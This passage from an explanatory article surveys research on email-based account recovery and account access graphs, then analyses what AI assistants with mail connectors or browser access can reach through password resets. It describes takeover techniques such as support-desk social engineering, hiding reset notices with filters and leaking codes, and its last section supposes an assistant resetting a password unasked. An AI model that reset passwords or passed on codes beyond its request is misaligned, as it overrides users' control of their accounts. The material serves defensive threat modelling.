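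Many owners would probably be slow to notice that an intruder had reset their password. In the same measurements, 45 of the 109 sites sent no notice after a reset that the password had changed. Only seven told the user that all open sessions would end. If old sessions keep working, an owner already logged in on a phone can keep using the account alongside the intruder.

When two-factor authentication is on, the timing of the second check matters. In *Lost & Found*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Rao and Sonkeri (2025) presented an audit of account recovery at 22 popular websites that offered two-factor authentication. They found at least one weakness at every site but didn't report how many sites had each one, so the audit doesn't show how common each weakness is.

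Some sites never asked for the second factor during recovery, which left the recovery channel as the only barrier. Others asked for it only after the user had set a new password. That keeps the intruder out, but the owner's old password stops working, and they can't log in again without doing another reset. An intruder can repeat this as often as they like.

Rao and Sonkeri also describe sites that skip the second factor when the request comes from a device they recognise. In their example, the attacker has physical access to the owner's computer. Requests from an assistant that works through its user's browser would probably also appear to come from a recognised device.

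### Asking a website to remove the second factor

Wang and colleagues tested only automatic procedures. An intruder could also write to a company's support staff and claim to have lost the phone that receives the codes. Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) tried this on accounts they had created, in *We've Disabled MFA for You*.

The researchers opened accounts on 71 websites in August and September 2022 and turned on two-factor authentication. After a week they posed as users who had lost the second factor and any backup codes but still knew the password and could read the inbox. Where a site offered no automated way to recover the account, they wrote to its support staff and said they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet. They got back into 37 accounts, or 52.1 percent, and lost access to 30. The other four companies had not answered by the time the researchers submitted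 their paper.

Amft and colleagues recovered 37 of 71 accounts, or 52.1 percent. Wang and colleagues cite that figure as the share of accounts that email access alone could recover, which is too high because it includes every kind of successful recovery. Amft and colleagues report that inbox access was sufficient for 26 of the 71 accounts, or 37 percent, and six of those 26 used email as the second factor. Because the researchers still had their passwords, even the lower figure measures only how often inbox access gets someone past the second factor. An intruder would also have to reset the password, and Amft and colleagues did not test the two steps together.

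The researchers' correspondence with the companies still gives little reason to rely on support staff to catch an impostor. Four sites restored access at once without asking for anything. Three waited between 3 and 14 days to give the real owner time to object, but sent the warnings to the inbox that an intruder would be reading. Ten relied on facts about the account, such as when it was created or where the owner usually logged in, and old mail can supply some of these. Nine sites explicitly warned that they would not restore access, but later did.

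Ten other companies refused to help anyone without the second factor or the agreed backup, and 13 asked for identifying documents such as a government ID or a bank receipt, which the researchers declined to send. The sample mixed 28 highly ranked sites, 27 random ones and 16 that the researchers picked by hand, some for their unusual recovery rules, so 37 percent is not an estimate for the web as a whole. That figure still suggests that Wang and colleagues' 6 of 33 is too low for an intruder willing to write to support.

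### Usernames, unusual logins and banks

The largest and oldest count dates from 2017, when Li and colleagues started from the 500 most visited websites. They could create an account with a recovery procedure at 239 of them. Email alone was enough to reset the password at 213 of those 239, or 89 percent. The researchers then looked for reasons an intruder with a new password might still fail to log in.

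One obstacle was an unknown username. At 178 of the 213 sites the email address served as a username, and another 23 would email a forgotten username. At the other 12, an intruder could reset the password but might not know the username, so the count fell to 201. This obstacle disappears at sites that start a reset from the email address and log the user in at the end.

The other reason was that some sites check for unusual logins. To find them, Li and colleagues logged in to each site once a day for a week from the same computer. Three weeks later they tried again with a different browser and operating system, through networks that made them appear to be in another country. Only 14 of the 239 sites blocked them or asked for further proof. Removing the seven of those that were still in the count left 194 sites, or 81 percent, that Li and colleagues judged open to takeover.

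Such checks can work very well against strangers. Li and colleagues cite Google's report that its system, which weighs more than 120 signals, prevented 99.7 percent of account compromises. The checks are less useful against someone who can read the inbox, because the extra proof is often an emailed code. When Krause and colleagues logged in to 96 sites, 19 sites asked them to confirm the login by email and only two by text message. Li and colleagues may therefore have overestimated security by treating all of these sites as safe. Wang and colleagues left the checks out of their analysis because websites don't disclose how the checks work. They also assumed that the intruder knew the username.

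Banks and payment companies were the clearest exception. Li and colleagues could examine only six financial sites, but none reset a password by email alone. These sites usually required several proofs, such as an emailed code and a security question or personal information. In *SMS Goes Nuclear*, Jin, Ji and colleagues (2021) also found that financial services had the strictest checks among the 201 online services they examined.

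Wang and colleagues' sample included five financial companies, but the results don't show how strong this exception is. The researchers do not name the sites that resisted email, and they assumed the intruder already knew personal details such as the owner's date of birth and social security number. Under that assumption, a bank that asks for both an emailed code and a social security number counts as open to email alone. Li and colleagues, by contrast, assumed the intruder knew nothing about the owner.

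Wang and colleagues' assumption is probably closer to the truth for a mailbox with years of old messages. Li and colleagues cite research by Egelman and others that found credit card numbers in 16 percent of people's main email accounts and social security numbers in 20 percent. A bank's extra question doesn't help much if the answer is in an old attachment, but it offers more protection when the intruder sees only new mail.

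Li and colleagues made no exception for sites with optional two-factor authentication. Only 35 of their 239 sites offered it, all of them left it off by default, and by one 2015 estimate no more than 6.4 percent of Google's customers used it. In 2024, 33 of Wang and colleagues' 50 sites offered it. The samples differ too much for a direct comparison, but large sites that offer a second factor are now much more common than Li and colleagues' figures suggest.

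Most websites continued to reset passwords by email over the same period. A 2010 survey of 150 websites by Bonneau and Preibusch found that 80 percent did so, according to Wang and colleagues. Li and colleagues found 89 percent in 2017, and when they rechecked their 239 sites in April 2019, the number that accepted email alone had risen. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 sample, 48 sites accepted a password as the only proof of identity, and 43 of those (90 percent) let users reset it with email alone.

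### Accounts that open further accounts

These counts include only the accounts that the inbox opens by itself. Jin and colleagues measured what happens when an intruder then uses the contents of each captured account. Their intruder started with the victim's phone number and the ability to read codes texted to it, instead of access to email.

That was enough to open 74 percent of the websites directly. About 10 percent could be opened through one intermediate account, and smaller shares needed two. About 4 percent could not be opened. The groups overlap because one service may offer several ways in.

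Intermediate accounts help an attacker because they display information that other services accept as proof. After logging in, Jin and colleagues could see a phone number on 54 percent of the websites, a real name on 49 percent and a national identity number on 12 percent. Mobile apps showed more, and 41 percent of them displayed identity numbers. Email accounts were the most useful intermediate step, since an emailed code or link was the second most common proof, after a text code. All four large mail providers that Jin and colleagues checked, including Gmail and Outlook, accepted a text code alone.

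The first step opened most of the accounts reached in this study. The same is probably true of an inbox, which can open an even larger share of sites at that step. The later steps add fewer accounts, but these tend to be accounts whose owners or operators took more care over security.

An inbox can also open accounts indirectly, through sites that let users log in with an account at a provider such as Google or Facebook. Fifteen of Wang and colleagues' 50 sites and 136 of Li and colleagues' 239 offered this, but neither study counted how many more accounts it exposes. An intruder who resets a Facebook password by email, and gets past any second factor, can then enter every site where the owner logs in with Facebook. Being able to read someone's Gmail is not enough to do the same with Google, because the intruder would need control of the Google account itself.

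### From popular websites to one person's accounts

All of these researchers studied sites that would give them an account, which shaped the results. Krause and colleagues had to pass over 291 sites to find their 111, for instance because a site charged a fee or banned the new account. Li and colleagues could not open accounts at most online banks, which required a local phone number or an existing membership. The percentages are therefore least informative about some of the accounts that people would most hate to lose. They also don't cover small websites, such as a local clinic's booking page or a club's membership system, which may never have offered a second factor.

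Test accounts are also new and nearly empty. One company told Amft and colleagues that it was letting them back in because they had hardly used the account. It might check a request more carefully if the account held ten years of purchases, but tests on new accounts can't show whether it would.

These results also go out of date. Between 2017 and April 2019, 41 of the 239 sites that Li and colleagues studied changed their recovery procedures or stopped offering accounts that the researchers could check. If the 50 sites that Wang and colleagues studied have changed at the same rate since the autumn of 2024, eight or nine of them no longer work as described. Readers can't check which, because Wang and colleagues withhold the names of the sites where they found possible weaknesses. An account owner has to go through a service's reset procedure to find out what it does.

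## Mapping what your own inbox can open

Checking each account's reset procedure shows which accounts the inbox opens directly, but not which accounts those open in turn. A payroll service, for example, may send reset messages only to the owner's work address. If the account that manages the work address's domain resets through the personal inbox, someone who reads that inbox can still get into payroll, and the payroll account's own settings won't show this.

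Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues (2019), in *User account access graphs*, introduced a diagram for finding such connections. It covers everything that can help someone get into an account, including devices, documents and the letterbox at home, since some companies send credentials by post. Buccafurri (2024) describes the same problem from the side of the service, which has no control over the rules of any other system it relies on for recovery or sign-in.

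### Nodes, arrows and colours

Each node in an account access graph is an account, a device or a credential, such as a password or a fingerprint. An arrow from one node to another means that the first helps to open the second. If several arrows of the same colour lead to a node, a person needs all of the items they come from. Arrows of different colours are alternatives. *PyTac* (Cooper, 2024) points out that a colour has meaning only at the node where the arrows arrive, so red arrows leading to the bank account are unrelated to red arrows leading to the phone.

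Formally, the graph is a triple *G* = (*V*, *E*, *C*), where *V* is the set of nodes, *C* is the set of colours and *E* ⊆ *V* × *V* × *C* is the set of arrows. Each arrow has a start node, an end node and a colour. All the arrows of one colour at an account make up one login or recovery method.

*I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a phone and a mailbox. A person can unlock the phone with a fingerprint, shown by red arrows from the locked phone and the fingerprint to "unlocked phone", or with a PIN, shown by blue arrows from the locked phone and the PIN. This phone shows full text messages on its lock screen, so another arrow runs from the locked phone to the text messages. The mail provider lets the owner reset a forgotten password with a texted code, so an arrow also runs from the text messages to the mailbox. A thief who has the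 locked phone can therefore get into the mailbox without the PIN, the fingerprint or the mailbox password.

The example has two nodes for the mailbox. One stands for the full account, which the password opens and which allows changes to the security settings. The other stands for an open session, where a person can use the mail but may not be able to change the password. An assistant connected to a mailbox usually has access closer to that of an open session, which is enough to read reset messages from other services.

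### Recovery routes that are easier than the login

An account has a *backdoor* if an attacker can get in through a recovery method but not through the login methods alone. The recovery method may belong to a connected account. For example, a backdoor into a Google account is also a backdoor into every site where the owner signs in with Google.

Whether a backdoor exists depends on what the attacker can do. In the phone example, someone who persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card has a backdoor, because they can receive the texted code and reset the mailbox password. The thief with the locked phone has one too. Someone who has stolen the mailbox password doesn't need a backdoor, because they can log in normally.

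Hammann and colleagues looked for backdoors open to four kinds of attacker: one who can receive the victim's text messages, one who has stolen passwords, one who can guess weak secrets such as security answers, and one who has stolen a device. Anyone deciding whether to connect an assistant to their mail would want to add a fifth attacker, who can read the inbox but has no other access.

*Generating Account Access Graphs Using Open-Source Intelligence Data* (Tajali, 2024) explains a numerical test that also comes from the 2019 work. The owner rates how hard each item is to obtain, adds up the ratings within each method, and gives the account the score of its easiest method. The owner then deletes the recovery arrows and recalculates the score. If the score rises, the account may have a backdoor.

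Suppose a bank requires a password and a texted code at login, and lets customers reset a forgotten password using an emailed link and a texted code. If the password is rated 5, text messages 3 and the inbox 2, the login scores 5 + 3 = 8 and the recovery route scores 2 + 3 = 5. The account takes the lower score, 5. It would score 8 without the recovery route, so it has a backdoor, although access to the inbox alone isn't enough to use it. The ratings are guesses, and different ones could change the result.

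### Working out the reach of a mailbox

Finding a mailbox's reach takes no ratings, only a list and some patience. Ismail, Symeonidou and Suchanek (2015), in *DIVINA*, built a web tool on the same principle before account access graphs existed. They wrote each dependency as a rule, such as "the Gmail password and the second factor together give access to Gmail", and had the program apply the rules until nothing new followed. An owner can do this on paper:

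1. List all accounts, including other mailboxes and any account that manages a domain.
2. Next to each account, write down every recovery method and everything that method requires. Note any other route in, such as signing in with Google.
3. Mark the mailbox as open.
4. Go through the list and mark each account that has at least one method for which everything required is already open.
5. Repeat step 4 until a complete pass adds nothing.

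In set notation, with *R*ₙ for everything open after *n* passes:

*R*₀ = {mailbox}

*R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ ∪ {*a* : *m* ⊆ *R*ₙ for some method *m* of *a*}

The second line adds every account *a* that has a method *m* whose requirements are all in *R*ₙ. The process must stop because the list is finite and each pass either adds an account or is the last. The owner can check the accounts in any order and get the same result, since opening one account never blocks access to another.

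### An example with eleven accounts

This example follows a hypothetical small-business owner with eleven accounts besides a main mailbox. For each account, the table shows what can open it other than its own password, and the pass in which someone who can read the main mailbox gains access.

| Account | What opens it | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Main mailbox | 1 |
| Social network | Main mailbox | 1 |
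| Forum | Main mailbox | 1 |
| Photo storage | Main mailbox | 1 |
| Work chat | Main mailbox | 1 |
| Domain registrar | Main mailbox | 1 |
| Work mailbox | Domain registrar | 2 |
| Payroll | Work mailbox | 3 |
| Code host | Main mailbox and authenticator app | – |
| Bank | Main mailbox and text message | – |
| Old mailbox | Nothing on this list | – |

In the first pass, the intruder opens six accounts. In the second, they use the registrar account to redirect mail for the business's domain, so they receive new messages sent to the work mailbox. In the third, they request a reset for the payroll account and receive the message there. A fourth pass adds nothing, so the reach of the main mailbox is 8 of the 11 accounts.

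Small changes to the setup can alter this number. Many services that use an authenticator app also issue backup codes in case the owner loses the phone with the app. If the owner has saved the code host's backup codes in the main mailbox, the mailbox supplies both things the code host requires, and the reach rises to 9. Ismail and colleagues warn of a similar case, in which someone protects a Gmail account with a second factor and then sends its recovery codes to an Apple mail address that can also reset the Gmail password. In both cases the codes are in old mail, so an intruder who sees only new messages would not find them.

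If the registrar alone stops accepting email resets, the reach drops from 8 to 5, because the work mailbox and payroll are no longer reachable either. The same change at the shop would only reduce it to 7. Moving payroll's recovery elsewhere would protect only payroll, and the intruder could still read the business's mail. The owner would probably worry about payroll first, though, and might well consider the registrar the least interesting account on the list because it's only used once a year to renew a domain.

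### Starting from the old mailbox

The old mailbox is the main mailbox's recovery address, so someone who gets into the old mailbox can reset the main mailbox's password in the first pass. The reverse does not work, because the main mailbox does not open the old one. The six accounts that need only email follow in the second pass, the work mailbox in the third and payroll in the fourth. The old mailbox therefore opens nine of the other eleven accounts, all except the code host and the bank.

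A long, unique password on the main mailbox would not change this. If recovering the main mailbox also required an authenticator code, the old mailbox would not open any other account in this example. The owner may hardly remember the old mailbox, and an attacker may not have to break into it. In the Twitter and ctx takeovers, the attackers registered a dormant address or bought an expired domain.

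Owners often also make the main mailbox the recovery address of the old one. The graph then contains a *cycle*, a path of arrows that leads back to where it began. An intruder who enters either mailbox can get into the other and then the same eight accounts, so the pair is only as secure as the mailbox that is easier to enter.

### Is the inbox a master key?

Li, Wang and Sun titled their 2018 paper on account recovery *Email as a Master Key*. Websites' recovery rules support that description, but they don't show how people connect their own accounts and devices. Hammann and colleagues interviewed 20 people about this in February and March 2020, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked first about each person's devices and how they unlocked them, then about where they kept passwords, which mailboxes they had, how they would recover each account, where they used one account to sign in to another,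 and which devices stayed logged in. Participants who didn't know how an account's recovery worked could check its settings. The interviewer then showed them the finished graph of their accounts and devices and discussed its weak points with them.

The graphs had between 30 and 59 nodes, and seven of the 20 contained at least one cycle. In three of the cycles, two mailboxes were recovery addresses for each other. In two others, a password manager held the password to a cloud service, which gave access to the password manager.

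A cycle between mailboxes can undo the protection of keeping them separate. Several participants used different mailboxes for different purposes, mostly to reduce spam and notifications. One participant had three, one for important things, one for university, and one for social media and creative projects. Two of these mailboxes could each open the other through a cycle, so an intruder in either could reach the accounts of both.

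The researchers calculated a *centrality score* for each node to find the most important one in each graph. They began with each node's *access sets*, the smallest combinations of items that can open it, directly or through other nodes. A node gets one point for each access set that consists of it alone, half a point for each set it shares with one other item, a third of a point for each set it shares with two, and so on. Every node gets at least one point, because it counts as opening itself.

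In the eleven-account example, the main mailbox scores 10: one point for itself, eight for the accounts it opens alone, and half a point each for the code host and the bank. The old mailbox scores 11, because it opens itself and, through the main mailbox, everything the main mailbox opens. The registrar scores 3. A phone that stays signed in to the main mailbox, receives the owner's text messages and runs the authenticator app would score 14. Once unlocked, it opens ten of the eleven accounts, all except the old mailbox.

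A device was the most central node in 14 of the 20 graphs of participants' real setups, and in eight of those 14 the device was a phone. In three of the other six graphs, the most central node was a password that opened an email or provider account with many connections. One participant's fingerprint was the most central node because it unlocked a phone, a tablet and a laptop.

This qualifies the "master key" description without refuting it. Any device that stays signed in to a mailbox opens nearly everything the mailbox opens and often more, so it will tend to score higher even if the mailbox is very important. The score also doesn't account for how hard an item is to get. Someone on another continent can break into a mailbox, but a thief has to take the phone and usually unlock it. What an assistant can open depends largely on whether it connects to the mailbox alone or works on a computer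 where its user is already signed in to everything.

The participants were 19 to 40 years old, many of them probably students, and had volunteered for a study about account security. Their graphs show that cycles and central devices occur in ordinary setups, but we can't estimate from 20 volunteers how common they are in the population. Even in this fairly interested group, nobody had a complete view of their own setup, and some had not turned on two-factor authentication for the mailbox that most of their accounts depended on.

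### Recovery addresses and the risk of being locked out

Removing a recovery option that looks risky on the map may leave the owner with no way back in after a lost password. Ismail and colleagues count the risk of a break-in separately from the risk of a lockout. In their example, a woman can open her Gmail account with its password, or reset that password through any of three other mailboxes. An attacker needs only one of the four passwords to get in, but she would have to forget all four to lose access.

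Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, measured both risks for 94 Google users and 91 Apple users. In January 2023, participants from the United States and Germany logged in to their accounts, checked their settings and reported which ones they had turned on and which devices they used for them. The researchers used scripts to turn each participant's answers into a graph.

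They rated passwords as low security, texted codes and authenticator apps as medium, and hardware security keys as high. An account that required several proofs got the rating of the strongest, and one that accepted any one of several got the rating of the weakest. Most Apple accounts rated medium and most Google accounts rated low, even though 68 percent of the Google users had turned on two-factor authentication. The main reason for the low ratings was that about 80 percent of them had also registered a recovery email address.

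That result assumes the worst case. Büttner and Gruschka did not ask how people protected their recovery mailboxes, so they rated all of them low. The survey therefore shows that most of these Google accounts depended on the security of a second mailbox, but not how well that mailbox was protected.

For the risk of lockout, they traced each login or recovery method back to the thing the user would need in hand. In one of their examples, a person can get in either with a memorised password and a tablet or phone, or with the phone alone:

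(memory ∧ (tablet ∨ phone)) ∨ phone

The phone is enough by itself, so this shortens to:

(memory ∧ tablet) ∨ phone

This person can lose any one of the three and still get in. Losing the phone and the tablet would lock them out, and so would losing the phone and forgetting the password.

Ten of the Google users and 17 of the Apple users could be locked out by losing a single item, which was the phone in all ten Google cases and 16 of the Apple ones. One of the Google users needed both a phone and a memorised password, so losing the phone would lock the owner out without letting a thief in. Büttner and Gruschka's conclusion that the phone would also be enough to get into these accounts therefore doesn't follow.

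A phone number can cause the same trouble. One of the 20 people Hammann and colleagues interviewed moved to another country, lost the old number, and was then locked out of two mailboxes for 30 days.

### What people leave off the map

The procedure covers only the accounts a person lists at the start, and people forget many of them. For an undergraduate project at the University of Edinburgh, Tajali asked ten people to list their accounts, then searched for accounts belonging to them with publicly available tools. The searches found between 6 and 17 unlisted accounts per person. One participant had listed six accounts, and the tools found 19. People probably left out some accounts because they named the ones they used most and didn't try to be complete. But an old, forgotten account can still hold a reused password or a stored payment card.

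The searches also found login methods that participants had not mentioned. For example, some accounts they had listed under an email address also accepted a phone number as the login name. An owner can therefore remember an account but still map the ways into it incorrectly.

A mail archive is a good place to look for forgotten accounts, because most services send a welcome message or a receipt. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs* (2021), a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, proposes building the graph automatically from the archive and from the personal data that privacy laws require companies to hand over on request.

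Some connections, such as the card digits that linked Honan's Amazon and Apple accounts, don't appear in any account's recovery settings. To find them, Jin and colleagues record what is visible inside each account, including bank card numbers, the names of friends and relatives, and details of past activity. They also record links between accounts, such as an Expedia account that opens without further checks once its owner has logged in to Gmail.

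Recovery through support staff is harder to draw, and Büttner and Gruschka left Apple's customer service out of their graphs for that reason. They also could not represent how Google asks for different proofs depending on the device and other circumstances of a login. A graph can therefore miss a way in, or show one that Google would block. An owner who wants to see the worst case can draw any arrow they are unsure about.

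The map also goes out of date. Radomirović (2025) notes in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* that services add and remove ways of getting into accounts while users change their own setups. A new phone number, a changed recovery address or a newly connected assistant is a reason to redraw the map.

An attacker can also change what opens what during an attack. The basic graph shows these links but not who holds each item at a given moment. Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues extended it in *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* to record this, so that an analyst can follow an attack step by step as people gain and lose access. The pen-and-paper procedure counts only what the intruder gains. In the eleven-account example, an intruder who has reached the main mailbox through the old one can replace the main mailbox's recovery address with their own. The owner then loses a way back in,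 but the map still shows it.

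## What an assistant receives with permission to read and send mail

A user can give an assistant access to a mailbox in three ways. The most common is a *connector*, a link between the assistant and the mail provider with a defined set of permissions. The user can also let the assistant operate a web browser that is already logged in to the mail, or tell it the mailbox password. An assistant can read password reset messages in all three cases, but what else it can do varies widely.

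### Connector, browser or password

Connectors usually rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on an account without receiving its password. The user logs in on the provider's own page, which lists the access the program is requesting. If the user agrees, the provider issues a token, a long string that the program attaches to every later request. The token works only for the *permission scopes* the user approved, which are named sets of actions such as reading or sending. Mail scopes don't cover the mailbox's password or recovery address, and the user can cancel the token without changing the password.

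A connector can keep working when the user is away. Microsoft's offline_access permission lets a program see and update the data it has access to "even when users are not currently using the app". OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists this permission.

An assistant that uses the user's logged-in browser can search, send and delete mail and set up filters, with no scopes to limit it. The mail website accepts the browser's requests because the user logged in earlier, and it generally can't distinguish the user's clicks from the assistant's. Providers often ask for the password again before allowing a change to the password or recovery address, but this helps only if the browser hasn't saved the password. The assistant can also use the browser to open other websites, including their "forgot password" pages.

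The password gives the most access, at least if the mailbox has no second factor. Whoever has it can log in from any computer and replace the recovery address. A Google or Microsoft password also gives access to the owner's stored files and to the websites where the owner signs in with that account. The owner can withdraw this access only by changing the password and ending open sessions. A password typed into a chat may stay in the chat history.

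### What the scopes cover

Google and Microsoft divide mail permissions along similar lines. The last column shows what each adds to reset power.

| Permission | Google | Microsoft | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers only | gmail.metadata | Mail.ReadBasic | Shows which services write to the owner, and any code in a subject line |
| Read | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read | Shows reset links, sign-in links and codes, which is enough to complete a reset |
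| Send | gmail.send | Mail.Send | Allows impersonation and requests to support desks; with reading, can pass codes on |
| Modify | gmail.modify | Mail.ReadWrite | Can hide reset messages and security notices |
| Change settings | gmail.settings.basic | MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | Can hide future notices automatically, and in some cases forward mail |

Permissions with similar names can grant different powers. Google defines gmail.modify as permission to read, compose and send mail, while Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite excludes sending. Google's scope for drafts, gmail.compose, also includes sending, so an owner who wants a program to write drafts in Gmail but never send them has to rely on the program's design.

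Google's gmail.modify permission lets a program move messages to the trash but not delete them permanently without putting them there first. This protects the owner from losing mail, but a program can still hide a warning by trashing it, as Mat Honan's attackers did with Apple's password reset message.

The settings permissions matter because a rule keeps working after the program that created it loses access. Outlook's inbox rules can forward or delete matching messages, although an organisation can block forwarding to outside addresses. Microsoft notes that its settings permission doesn't include permission to send mail, but a program can still use it to create a rule that makes the mail server forward messages. Gmail filters can also forward mail, but only to an address already verified for forwarding. Google has another scope for settings such as who can manage the mailbox, and reserves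 it for administrators.

None of these scopes excludes reset messages. They divide access by action, not by sender or subject, so an assistant that can read newsletters can also read messages from the bank. In some Enterprise workspaces, OpenAI lets administrators block ChatGPT's access to Outlook messages that have chosen sensitivity labels. But those labels mark confidential documents and mail, and a reset message from an outside website would not normally have one unless the organisation added it on arrival.

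Headers-only access comes closest to preventing resets, because it withholds the body, where reset links appear. Microsoft's Mail.ReadBasic covers everything except the body, preview, attachments and extended properties, and Google's gmail.metadata covers headers and labels. Both include the subject line, where some services put login codes so that they show up in phone notifications. A program with either permission can read the code in an email with the subject "482913 is your login code". Headers also reveal where the owner has accounts, so an intruder can learn where to request a reset.

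Google has narrower scopes for add-ons, which are small programs that run inside Gmail. Some of these scopes let an add-on view messages only while it is running or while the user interacts with it. That makes it harder for the add-on to watch for password-reset messages around the clock, but it could still read one that the user opened.

Microsoft also distinguishes between *delegated* permissions, which a program uses on behalf of a signed-in user, and *application* permissions, which need no signed-in user. The application version of Mail.Read covers every mailbox in an organisation unless administrators restrict it to particular ones. Without that restriction, an assistant with this permission can read every employee's reset messages, including those of people who have never used the assistant.

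### Why "read your email" understates the grant

Google describes gmail.readonly as permission to "View your email messages and settings", and Microsoft's short label for Mail.Read is "Read user mail". Both descriptions are accurate, but a person who reads them is likely to think of privacy and ask whether they mind a program seeing their letters and receipts. The descriptions omit that the program will also see the proof of identity that most of the person's other accounts accept.

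A mail provider such as Google would find it hard to be more specific, because it doesn't know which websites a user has joined or how each one handles a lost password. Google classes gmail.readonly, the permission to read mail, as "restricted", its highest level, and requires a security assessment of programs that store or transmit such data on servers. It puts gmail.send, the permission to send mail, one level lower. Microsoft, by contrast, lists neither the delegated permission to read mail nor the one to send it as requiring an administrator's consent.

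The assistant's reach can also grow after the user grants access. The permission covers only the mailbox, but the accounts the assistant can reach through it depend on which accounts the user has and how they reset lost passwords. In the earlier example, the small-business owner's main mailbox opened 8 of 11 other accounts. If the owner connects an assistant and then joins an online pharmacy and a tax service that both reset passwords by email, the assistant can reach 10 of 13. The token and its scopes don't change, so neither the mail provider nor the assistant's developer has a reason to ask the owner for permission again.

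The assistant may create some of the new accounts itself. When asked to book a table or try out software, an assistant with a browser may register with the user's email address and confirm the registration from the inbox. The user may never learn the password, and would then normally log in through an email reset. They are also less likely to turn on a second factor for an account they hardly know about, or to remember it when they map their accounts.

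In a workplace, the permission can also extend to more mailboxes later. Mail.Read.Shared, which OpenAI's Outlook app requests, covers all the mail a user can access, including shared mailboxes. If a colleague then gives the user access to the mailbox the company used to register its web hosting, the assistant's permission covers that mailbox too. ChatGPT requires the exact address of a shared mailbox before using it, but this limit is in the product, not in Microsoft's permission.

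### Having reset power and being able to use it

An assistant that can read a reset message still needs a way to request one and a way to use the link or code. Most connectors provide neither, because both steps happen on another company's website.

| Step | Connector: read only | Connector: read and send | Browser logged in to mail | Mailbox password, used in a browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request the reset | No | Only by writing to support staff | Yes | Yes |
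| Read the link or code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enter it and set a password | No | No, but can send it to someone who can | Yes | Yes |
| Hide the notice | No | Only with permission to modify mail or settings | Yes | Yes |
| Take over the mailbox itself | No | No | Usually only after retyping the password | Yes, unless a second factor stops it |

The first column describes an assistant with no other tools, which is increasingly rare. An assistant that also has a browser that can fill in forms can complete all three steps of a reset, even if the browser has never been logged in to anything. An owner therefore has to consider an assistant's tools together, because permission to read mail and permission to browse the web may each seem minor, and a settings page may list them separately.

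An assistant with read-only access to an inbox can still contribute to an account takeover. An outsider can request a password reset from their own computer, and then needs only the code sent to that inbox. The assistant would have to reveal the code, for example by email, in a shared document or in a web address it opens.

Ordinary password resets start on a web page, so permission to send mail matters more for accounts that are harder to reset. The assistant could write to support staff from the owner's real address. Researchers did this successfully with some companies, claiming to have lost their second factor.

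A website may still show a puzzle meant to stop automated requests, or ask for a code from the owner's phone. An assistant that can read only mail can't supply that code, but one working on the owner's computer may be able to if text messages also appear there.

### What current connectors do by default

All four large companies now have assistants that can send mail, with some form of approval before sending. The companies are generally less strict about letting assistants read mail.

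OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings:

- "Always ask" requires approval even for reading.
- "Allow read actions" requires it only for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets ChatGPT decide which actions are minor enough to skip it.
- "Allow all actions" removes the prompts.

The low-risk setting applies unless something overrides it. OpenAI's examples of riskier actions include sending an email and changing security settings, but not reading a message. OpenAI's Outlook app can request permission to read, modify and send mail and to change mailbox settings. In a managed workspace, an administrator must separately enable the actions the organisation allows. Tightening an approval setting doesn't withdraw permission the mail provider has already granted.

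OpenAI also lets eligible users create tasks that start when a new message arrives in Gmail, with conditions on the sender or subject. Once a user has set up such a task, ChatGPT can respond to incoming mail without a new request.

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, can read, draft, send, reply to and forward Gmail messages. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, it asks for approval before sending or forwarding by default, except in Auto mode. In that mode, an automated check looks for risky actions and lets the others go ahead, though Anthropic warns that it can miss some risky ones. The connector's headline description mentions drafting, summarising and searching, but the 24 tools listed on Anthropic's *Gmail* page also include ones that create filters and move messages to the trash.

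Google's assistant, Gemini, can send mail from within Google's office programs. It first shows a preview card, where the user can edit and confirm the message, according to Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026). Not every version of Gemini has been able to do this. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reviewer asked Google's chatbot to send an email, and it replied that it couldn't.

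Google also runs a Gmail server that other companies' assistants can connect to. It offers nine tools for searching, reading, labelling and drafting, but none for sending. Its setup instructions nevertheless include the gmail.compose scope, a permission that covers sending. If Google added a sending tool, the existing permission would allow it. In general, a connector's scopes limit what it can do, and the developer decides how much of that to use.

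Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which carries out tasks across Microsoft's office programs, can send, reply to and forward email through Outlook. Microsoft tells users that they approve each action before it happens, but in its FAQ it promises explicit approval only for "sensitive" actions. Microsoft added sending to the separate Copilot Chat in 2026. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, that feature is on by default for licensed users.

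These details change quickly. An older Anthropic help page described Claude's Gmail connector as read-only and unable to create, send or modify emails. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* later reported an update that let it send, reply to and forward them.

Requiring approval before an assistant sends mail is a sensible protection against embarrassing messages, and it blocks one way of passing on a verification code. It does little to limit the assistant's ability to reset passwords on other accounts, because that ability comes from reading mail. Google ranks permission to read mail above permission to send it, which fits this risk better than approval settings that treat reading as the less risky permission.

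### When an assistant uses a code without being asked

An assistant could use reset power even when no attacker is involved and it means no harm. Suppose a user asks it to download last month's invoice from a supplier's website. The website has logged the user out, and the assistant doesn't know the password, but the login page offers to email a code. The assistant requests the code, finds it in the inbox and logs in, which many users would be pleased with.

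Now suppose the website offers only a password reset. The assistant could follow much the same steps, but the user's old password would stop working, and the new one might exist only in the assistant's record of the conversation. Anyone else who shares the account would be locked out too. The user asked for an invoice and didn't mention passwords, so it is at best unclear whether they authorised the reset.

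Current rules for connectors don't clearly separate these cases. Anthropic says Claude accesses mail only when the user asks a question or requests an action that requires it. Fetching a login code could meet that condition, since the assistant needs the code to get the invoice. OpenAI lists changes to security settings among the actions that may need approval, which seems to cover a password reset. But its approval settings govern connected apps, and a reset in a browser happens on a website that may not be one of them.

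An assistant with these permissions and a browser can get into other accounts by using emailed login codes or resetting passwords, but the permissions don't show how often assistants do so unasked. Researchers could test this by giving assistants ordinary tasks that lead to a login page and recording whether they stop and ask, use a code or reset the password.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

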